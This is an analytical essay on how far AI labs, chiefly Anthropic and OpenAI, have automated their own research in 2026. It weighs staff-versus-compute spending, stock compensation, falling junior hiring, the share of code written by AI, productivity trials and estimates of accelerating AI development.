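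Comparing the two third quarters at least avoids seasonal differences. Between them, compute spending per employee rose by 78 per cent, from about $1.05 million to $1.86 million, and recorded staff costs per employee rose by 29 per cent. If the price of compute and *m* didn't change, the identity gives an elasticity of about 2.2, close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute. If *σ* is instead 0.5, the extra compute should have raised staff spending per dollar of compute spending from 24 to 42 cents. It fell to 17 cents, so *m* would have to have dropped by about 60 per cent, a very large shift away from human work. Two observations can't distinguish these explanations, and problems with both columns of figures could account for the entire fall from 24 to 17 cents.

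Revenue is an even worse basis for comparison. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15 per cent of it in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the latest year, according to Financial Express. Customer demand for Claude could have caused both changes without any automation of research.

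### Stock missing from the staff bill

Anthropic pays its staff mostly in equity. TechRadar puts stock-based compensation at about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion staff bill for the third quarter of 2026, which leaves $0.6 billion for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The $1.1 billion excludes restricted stock units.

These awards depend on the listing. Accounting rules don't treat a listing as probable until it happens, so staff could earn the awards for years without any expense appearing in the accounts. The expense for all the time they had already worked would then appear in the quarter of the listing.

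NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Anthropic would have recorded a charge of $2.9 billion if it had listed on 30 June 2026, and another $23.7 billion afterwards. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* later put the charge at $8.2 billion on listing and $24.1 billion afterwards. The total grew by $5.7 billion, almost the same as the $5.8 billion of new awards that, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), the board approved after June. Those new awards average about $1.1 million per employee, though Anthropic would not have divided them equally.

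The charge due on listing therefore rose by $5.3 billion in a few months. If all of that belongs to the third quarter, staff costs were about $7 billion instead of $1.7 billion, and the staff share was 42 per cent instead of 15. These figures are probably too high, because some of the $5.3 billion may belong to later weeks and the rules for these awards put more of the expense in the early years. Spreading the $23.7 billion evenly over the 2.1 years in which Anthropic expected to record it adds $2.8 billion a quarter to staff costs and makes the staff share 31 per cent.

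The staff share for the third quarter of 2025 also needs correcting for restricted stock. If staff earned the whole $2.9 billion evenly over the year to June 2026, that share rises from 19 to 37 per cent. The true correction is probably smaller, because Anthropic had far fewer staff and a much lower share price at the start of that year than at the end. With restricted stock included, the staff share may well have risen between the two third quarters instead of falling.

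A share sale may have inflated Anthropic's recorded staff costs in the second quarter of 2026. In an April tender offer, staff and other holders sold 179.9 million shares for $4.66 billion, or about $26 each. When employees sell shares for more than their fair value, accounting rules generally treat the excess as pay. According to Protos, the tender price equalled what investors had paid in the February funding round. Investors' preferred shares are often worth more than ordinary ones, so the tender price may have exceeded the ordinary shares' fair value. If every seller was an employee, each dollar of excess per share would have added $180 million to staff costs, and an excess of 81 cents a share would account for the whole drop in recorded staff costs between the second and third quarters. But the ordinary shares may have been worth as much as the buyers paid, since new investors were paying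 $58.90 a share by May, and in that case the offer added nothing to staff costs.

Anthropic also matches shares that its staff give to charity. For people with job offers made since May 2024, it gives one share for each share they donate. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports a $2 billion charge for this programme in the third quarter. That is more than the entire recorded staff bill, so the bill can't include it. Recruits who plan to give away much of their wealth might value the matching almost as highly as pay.

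According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, or about $22 million per current employee, though some holders have left the company. Accounting rules generally value an award on the day the company grants it, so these gains don't count as staff costs.

### Customers' compute and sales staff

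The table's main flaw, which including every share award would not fix, is that it doesn't separate research spending from other spending. The labour share of research is calculated from researchers' pay and spending on research compute, but Anthropic's compute bill also includes the cost of serving customers, and its staff bill covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. It also estimates that, after allowing for free use of Claude, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. Spending on these uses grew almost fivefold, while total compute spending grew less than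 fourfold. An outsider who used the total would underestimate how quickly research compute was growing and could miss a fall in the labour share.

No similar breakdown of staff costs is available. Recorded staff costs were about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026. The labour share of research was at most 34 per cent if all of that went to researchers, and at most 21 per cent if only half did. The mix of staff could also have changed. If researchers and engineers fell from 60 per cent of Anthropic's staff in September 2025 to 40 per cent a year later, their number would have risen by only 80 per cent while total staff grew by 170 per cent.

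The sales budget doesn't help separate the two groups. Sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times attributes most of the increase to fees for partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude.

The price of compute also changed. Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit, the same computing power would have cost $2.5 billion less under long-term contracts, and the recorded staff share would have been 19 per cent, the same as a year earlier.

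Compute spending also responds slowly. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab can hire a researcher within a few months, so the compute and staff spending in the ratio reflect decisions made at different times. The identity assumes that the lab can adjust both inputs freely, which is more reasonable over several years than from one quarter to the next.

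### OpenAI's staff and compute

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but The Information put its 2024 costs at about $700 million for salaries (before stock), $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The research compute figure was only part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI allowed for this and estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute that year, plus $2 billion on serving its models.

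Salaries were therefore about 41 per cent of combined spending on staff and research compute using The Information's figure of $1 billion for compute, but only 12 per cent using Epoch AI's $5 billion. The share differs more than threefold depending on whether training counts as research. Stock matters even more, because OpenAI had about 4,000 staff at the end of 2025 and the average stock award that year was $1.5 million. This implies a total of about $6 billion, more than eight times OpenAI's 2024 salary bill.

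OpenAI's workforce had also more than doubled each year, from about 770 in November 2023. Anthropic's had grown somewhat faster from a similar base.

Outsiders can sometimes find a lab's compute costs in its suppliers' accounts. For example, SpaceX's prospectus records one cloud agreement at $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. But Anthropic's much larger deals with Google and Amazon appear only within those companies' totals.

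Estimates for individual models avoid some of these problems, because they count only the people and compute that went into one project. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models. A similar estimate for a 2026 model would probably reveal more about the labour share of research than either company's total spending. But it would require knowing who worked on the model, and labs have become less willing to publish that information.

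### Spending on AI labour

In its November amendment, Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, a figure that bears more directly on automation. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value passed the monthly staff bill, excluding stock, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, by which time Claude wrote most of the company's code.

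List prices make the April comparison look more dramatic than it was. Staff costs, excluding stock, averaged about $150 million a month in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so internal use worth $150 million at list prices might have cost it only $22 million to provide. But Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and if it could have sold that computing power, it gave up closer to the full $150 million.

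A 250-fold increase over eight months means use doubled roughly every month. If growth was steady, internal use would have reached almost $5 billion a month at list prices by September, or about $0.7 billion at the 15-cent rate. The lower figure is more than three times the monthly staff bill excluding stock, and more than the recorded bill including stock. It would also be about a third of the compute Anthropic uses for research, training and internal purposes, if that category kept its earlier share of the total. These estimates assume steady growth and use a cost ratio from an earlier period, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

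Cunningham and colleagues estimated that inference would need to make up at least half of research spending before AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. The rough figure for September is below that level, even though it includes Claude's use by sales and operations staff. But spending that doubles every month could cross the threshold quickly. In a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan. On that reading, the company was telling investors that its success depended on automating research while its workforce grew 2.7-fold a year.

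### The accounts for 2027

Contracts that Anthropic has already signed put its compute costs on course to more than triple. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the year after September 2026, compared with about $21.7 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the previous year. If headcount again grows 2.7-fold, the average cost of an employee would have to rise by about 20 per cent to keep the staff share from falling.

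The listing will obscure this comparison at first. If the last quarter of 2026 otherwise resembles the third, the $8.2 billion charge will raise the recorded staff share from 15 per cent to about half, even if nobody's pay has changed. After that, the accounts should record restricted stock as staff earn it, so the first useful comparison of staff and compute spending at Anthropic will be between quarters of 2027. It will still cover the whole company unless Anthropic reports spending on research staff separately.

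## What personnel records show about whom the labs hire

Personnel records show how many junior engineers a lab hires, which company accounts don't. In October 2026, ten days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) used such records to describe how the company's hiring had changed as its staff came to rely on AI agents.

Two of the four authors, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, are economists at Anthropic. Nathan Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV. The four had employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on candidates, according to Wallstreetcn. They also interviewed 17 employees. For an earlier in-house study, summarised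 in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 interviews, but that study focused on how people worked.

### Fewer juniors among new technical staff

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of new technical hires | 27% (early 2025) | 9% (mid-2026) |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% (early 2025) | 14% (mid-2026) |
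| Technical share of all staff | 61% (a year earlier) | 56% (2026) |

These are shares of a workforce that roughly tripled in a year. Technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms, but Anthropic hired even faster in sales, finance and recruiting.

The junior share of new technical hires fell by two-thirds, so the number of junior hires fell only if total technical hiring less than tripled. Anthropic's headcounts suggest that its technical hiring did roughly triple. If the company grew steadily at 2.7-fold a year and nobody left, it added about 260 people in the first quarter of 2025 and 900 in the second quarter of 2026. The technical share of all staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent, which implies that about 53 per cent of new hires were technical. If 61 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second had technical jobs, then on this rough estimate Anthropic hired about 43 junior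 technical staff in each quarter, while its more experienced technical hires rose from about 120 to about 440.

Hiring records give a better idea of what the company wants at the time than the junior share of existing staff, which also falls when juniors are promoted.

Most of the dated evidence points to a change around the start of 2026. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as finding that junior job ads fell particularly sharply after December 2025. In January, staff in core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams were giving less weight to junior hiring.

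The fall in job advertisements also suggests that Anthropic itself chose to shift towards experienced staff. The shift is therefore poor evidence that young people are avoiding AI research or demanding an obsolescence rent.

### From doing the work to directing it

Wilmers and colleagues think that agents now do much of the work that junior staff used to do. Junior engineers mostly do well-defined tasks, such as writing routine code or finding bugs, and teams that relied heavily on Claude found that it could do more and more of these tasks. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein 2026) quotes one employee as saying that Claude's effect on the work of performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

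In March 2026, agents' combined running time passed employees' working time for the first time. By August, the interactive agents that staff direct were running for six hours for every hour their users worked, and for 19 hours in research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

To calculate the ratio, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of these interactive sessions, leaving out waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. A ratio of 6 means 240 agent hours a week for each employee, or six agents running throughout the working week. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the same agent hours would give a ratio of 4. The Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) also cautions that running time measures computation and tool use, not useful work.

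Agents can now produce more than people can check. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spend about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for someone to respond. At 250 words a minute, someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read everything their agents wrote, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Someone in finance and accounting would need 43 hours.

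Staff have responded by building tools to monitor agents, writing standing instructions for them and having one agent check another's work. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. Technical staff who don't manage anyone also spent 16 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, perhaps because they make more of the decisions now that agents do more of the coding.

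If senior engineers' attention is the bottleneck, a junior recruit may not be worth hiring even at a low salary. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a senior engineer spends five hours a week guiding a junior, who then does 35 hours of useful work. If the senior engineer could get 50 hours' worth of work by directing agents for those five hours, that would be a better use of the time even if the junior were unpaid. A recruit who needs little guidance leaves the senior engineer's time available and can also direct agents. This reasoning would explain why a lab with plenty of money might hire fewer juniors.

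Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about complex systems, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of their unread output may be worth little, in which case attention limits how much the agents produce but not how much the company achieves. The study also reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, which suggests that some of the extra work is useful. But customer demand was also surging, which alone could help a salesperson close more deals.

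### What managers say they want

Anthropic surveyed its managers in April 2026. About a third of those in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering reported "hiring less due to AI". Most said AI had led them to look for different skills.

The difference between the two groups matters for automated research because machine-learning teams' work is closer to research than that of ordinary software teams. But the answers are hard to interpret because the company was growing so fast. A manager who wanted ten people and hired six would truthfully report hiring less, even if the team had hired only three the year before. Managers also have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and they might overstate its role at a company where one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything".

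The interview scorecards are better evidence in one respect, because interviewers wrote them to choose candidates, not to explain AI's effects. Wilmers and colleagues used software to classify thousands of them. The share of technical assessments that mentioned a candidate's skill with AI tools rose from about 5 per cent in 2024 to 15 per cent in 2026, and the share of non-technical ones rose from 7 to 28 per cent. For technical candidates, interviewers wrote more about autonomy and judgement, and a smaller share of their comments concerned knowledge of a particular field.

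One hiring manager expected Claude's abilities to remain uneven across fields and wanted people who could move between them. The 2025 study had already found that Claude helped engineers succeed at tasks outside their usual expertise. Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

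This is close to what the theory of expertise predicts when machines take over the easier part of a job. The performance engineers are harder to explain, because their work is difficult and Anthropic was still advertising high salaries for it in August 2026. The company may have wanted people who could direct agents as well as write the code.

### A freeze, a new mix or a maturing company

Anthropic was still adding technical staff, and it was expanding its recruiting department faster than its technical teams. A company that expected to stop hiring soon would have little reason to do that.

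Ordinary growth explains part of the fall in the technical share. A young company often starts with engineers and adds salespeople and accountants once it has customers. Wilmers and colleagues think AI contributed too, because other staff can now write software for themselves. One sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three or four hours. Administrative teams also grew little as the company expanded, which is unusual. This fits the study's finding that agents had taken over much of the scheduling and email.

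Maturing could also account for some of the fall in junior hiring. As Anthropic's reputation and share price rose, it could attract experienced people who might have turned down a small start-up. The drop from 27 per cent to 9 per cent may also have partly brought Anthropic into line with other technology companies. According to the investment firm SignalFire, as reported in Shibu's *AI Is Taking Over Entry-Level Tech Jobs*, new graduates fell from 30 per cent of start-ups' hires in 2019 to under 6 per cent in 2024. New graduates and junior staff are not quite the same group, but 27 per cent looks unusually high for early 2025.

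The timing and the managers' explanations make it unlikely that maturing was the only cause. Wallstreetcn also describes a chart in the study showing that junior staff numbers grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Claude replacing junior work would produce this pattern. It could also arise if the roles with the most complex work had always favoured experienced people, and Anthropic needed more of those people as its models grew.

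The records suggest that the mix of staff changed and that AI was probably a substantial cause, though they can't show how large its effect was. They are better evidence that AI can do junior technical work than that it will soon do senior researchers' work. Anthropic multiplied its experienced technical hires, as though it expected to need them for long enough to repay the cost of recruiting them. That may not be very long when much of their pay is unvested stock.

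Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) cites a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing so close to Anthropic's stock-market listing. The company had an obvious interest in convincing investors that Claude saves labour, and nobody outside it has verified the figures. This weakens the explanation more than the basic counts, since a falling junior share is awkward publicity that Anthropic could easily have kept private. McCrory had written in July that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026), so he doesn't seem to have been looking for job losses everywhere.

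Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that more code is not necessarily better code and that staff did not adopt the tools at random. They also warn that much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy.

### What a control group would add

For output, the study compares 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not adopted them over the same period. The statistical method accounts for permanent differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started using agents. But engineers about to begin a large project might have been the keenest to adopt them, so the method can't rule out every other cause.

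Comparing hiring in teams that adopted agents early with hiring in teams that adopted them late would show how far the junior share might have fallen without agents. Suppose the junior share of new hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent in the early teams and from 27 to 21 per cent in the late teams over the same months. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, agents would account for 12 of the 18 points lost in the early teams, and the other 6 would have been lost anyway. This estimate could be too low if senior managers told every team to hire fewer juniors because of what the early adopters had achieved.

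Comparing Anthropic with other companies would avoid that problem. Observer's *A.I. Is Eroding the ‘Bottom Rungs’ of Career Ladders, Harvard Researchers Warn* (2025) describes a Harvard working paper that compared junior employment at firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not. A match for Anthropic would be much harder to find, since few companies triple their staff in a year and those that do are often AI companies too. The most useful comparison might be with another lab that grew as fast but gave its staff coding agents later.

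Personnel records can also miss automation when a company moves people instead of dismissing them. In 2026, employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. One team wrote short texts for Claude's website, such as its greetings, until AI took over most of that work. The team then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude, so a count of staff would show no change.

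### OpenAI's hiring plans

Most public information about OpenAI's hiring has been about its plans. In January 2026 Sam Altman said the company planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth. Two months later, the press reported a plan to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000.

The two statements conflict if Altman was announcing a hiring freeze, but not if he meant only that growth would be slower. OpenAI's workforce had more than doubled each year since 2023. Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 people within a year would be a 78 per cent increase, which is slower but still adds 3,500 people.

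OpenAI was still recruiting in August, when FirstIn counted 749 open jobs there. It was also reportedly hiring Lilian Weng to lead research on recursive self-improvement. It is unclear how close the company came to 8,000, and even a reliable total would not show whether it had cut junior technical hiring.

Altman's January remark is weak evidence of automation, because a chief executive can change a hiring plan within weeks, and a company that sells AI as a way to get more done with fewer people has a reason to say it will do so itself.

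### Smaller teams and the next generation of staff

*The future of the firm*, an essay by OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski, describes how companies might change if AI agents join the staff. They say they were both 24 when they began managing their own "teams" of AI agents. OpenAI published the essay on 28 October 2026 in *Intelligence Age*, its platform for essays on the future economy, with a note that it reflects the authors' views and not the company's. The essay relies on economic literature and contains no new data.

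PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, summarises three scenarios for how AI could enter a company. AI could come in beneath employees, who would move up to manage it. It could also work beside them as a colleague, or form new layers between them. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that an AI system that can do a wider range of work is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. Employees have to adopt a narrow tool one by one, whereas an executive can bring in a system that runs a whole team. If they are right, a lab's hiring could change slowly while agents handle separate tasks, then much faster once agents can run entire projects.

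They expect employees to have more control over their work, and many more small firms to operate alongside a few giant AI holding companies. Wilmers and colleagues likewise suggest that one-person start-ups might use many AI agents and earn billions in revenue. If such small firms did research for the labs under contract, a lab's headcount would be a weaker measure of how many people its research needed.

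Whether pay gaps widen or narrow probably depends on who can direct agents well. If a 24-year-old can do it almost as well as someone with twenty years' experience, agents would make beginners more productive and could narrow the gap. Anthropic's hiring suggests the opposite for now, since its managers have responded to agents by looking for more experienced people.

Hiring fewer beginners could also raise pay for experienced staff later. Hochstein observes that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops training juniors will eventually run short of seniors. Pay might then rise even if AI had stopped improving, and outsiders could mistake the increase for a sign of further automation.

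## What the share of code written by AI shows

Anthropic's personnel records suggest that coding agents took over much of the work the company used to give junior engineers. Companies more often describe this change by the share of their code that AI writes. That share has risen quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much human work is left, because companies count it in different ways and research involves much more than writing code.

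### What the percentages count

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later put the figure at 50 and then 75 per cent. These are shares of new code, so people may still have written most of the code that Google runs on.

Shares outside the AI labs have been lower. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft put its share at about 30 per cent in April 2025 and that Salesforce gave a similar figure. It also cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

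Anthropic has published the most detailed series, though its definition has changed along the way.

| Date | Share written by Claude | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| September 2026 | 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

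The January range comes from a spokesperson quoted by Fortune, and the September figure from the company's prospectus, as reported by Mint. Anthropic says the May figure is conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. The May figure also leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have claimed 90 per cent or more when they include these. Researchers write a lot of short-lived code to test ideas, so the May figure omits some of the code closest to research.

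### A forecast that came true late

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took this as a forecast about Anthropic alone and concluded that AI was probably not yet writing 90 per cent of the code even there.

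By Anthropic's company-wide figures, AI's share of code reached 90 per cent about a year after Amodei's three-to-six-month window ended. The twelve-month part of his forecast also failed, since Anthropic reported only a little over 80 per cent of merged lines in May 2026, after that deadline had passed. Most other companies were much further behind.

Even so, the share of code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits to 90 per cent in about 19 months. The company's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it would have been badly wrong to infer from Amodei's forecast that Anthropic would soon need fewer people, even if he had got the date right.

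### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 30 per cent of their time on coding, and AI removes 90 per cent of that work. This saves 27 per cent of their time, so their research goes about 1.37 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.27)). If AI removed all the coding, it would still go only 1.43 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on the share of time spent on coding. For an engineer who spends 80 per cent of their time on it, removing 90 per cent of that work makes them about 3.6 times as fast.

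Someone also has to check what the AI wrote. If the researcher used to spend 10 per cent of their time reviewing code and now spends 15 per cent, the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.28. If checking and correcting took as much extra time as the AI saved, research would go no faster, even if AI wrote nearly all the code.

A lab whose researchers work 1.37 times as fast could do the same amount of research with 73 people instead of 100, or keep all 100 and do 37 per cent more. AI's share of the code would be the same in both cases.

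AI's share of the code can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 and an agent writes 90, the agent's share is 90 per cent. It is also 90 per cent if the engineer still writes 100 lines and the agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written.

Anthropic's figures suggest that much of its code is additional to what the same work would once have needed. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to Mint, the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much. If each research project still needed the same amount of code, a researcher working 1.37 times as fast would produce only 1.37 times as much. Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' productivity, points out that faster coding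 can raise code output only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. A commenter on his essay gives the example that if other work originally took half the time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that people are using more code for each piece of other work than before.

Some of the additional code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise. The company was not going to hire anyone to do it, so counting it as four years of labour saved would be a mistake.

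The volume figures also show that the remaining 10 per cent is a poor measure of how much code people write. If output per engineer is 45 times its 2024 level and people write a tenth of it, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe at a company where one employee said in the spring that they had written no code for about five months. More likely, much of the remaining 10 per cent is automatically generated, or the volume and share figures count different things.

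### Trials of how much AI helps

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they measure how long people take to finish a task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known one in early 2025. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

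The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. But the gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters, because many of the labs' own estimates of uplift come from asking staff.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but found the results unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. If AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and didn't speed up the rest, and the first half stayed away, the trial would find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only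 very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

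This is a large difference between two models released within a few months of each other, and the task is real research engineering. But the difference doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. METR also chose the goal and the measure of success, and making those choices is the part of a researcher's job where people still have the clearest advantage.

Anthropic runs a similar test on models alone. It gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't imply that real training runs became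 52 times as fast. They do show that a lab no longer needs more people for well-specified optimisation.

According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 ordinary software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more merge requests, which are proposals to add code to a shared project. But they didn't complete significantly more of the tasks and product features in their tracking systems, or release significantly more software.

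Human review absorbed much of the gain. Merge requests took an average of 49 per cent longer to be accepted, the share that needed changes nearly doubled, and 14 per cent more employees reviewed code. Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on total employment. A frontier lab might do better, since its staff know the tools well and use newer models. It could also face the same problem on a larger scale, because its agents increase code output by far more than the 30 per cent at these firms.

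### Measures closer to research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's own research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (level 4, at which a person only supervises), up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above, and none was at level 5.

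Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It drew the tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

The index is a better measure of automated research than the code share, because it includes work such as choosing and interpreting experiments. But Claude in effect graded its own work. A modest improvement in Claude could also have moved many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it, so the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate the change. The time that tasks take also varies widely. If the tasks that Claude leads had taken 10 per cent of researchers' time, handing them over completely would speed up research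 by only 11 per cent.

OpenAI's September 2026 report is based on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The agents' output for a typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

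OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and that the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an ordinary frontier researcher is paid $1 million a year, so some of OpenAI's heaviest users may use AI with a list price higher than their own pay. OpenAI spends less to provide the AI than it charges customers, but budgets of this size would give managers a reason to compare hiring another researcher with adding more compute.

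The agents still need people. Over the six months before the report, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence that people do all the planning, because choosing one experiment over another takes only a few words. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company notes that it also had far more compute by then.

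One small change at OpenAI comes closer to showing reduced demand for labour. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Its members moved to other improvements, so the company needed less of this kind of work but not fewer people.

### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

Neither the index nor the agent hours measure whether AI models are improving faster. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration, but that finding is now largely out of date. Its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, gave rising estimates of the speed-up during the autumn. The card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

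METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku 5.5 system card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

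METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Faster hiring is also unlikely to explain the acceleration, since Anthropic's total staff grew at about the same rate before and after September 2025.

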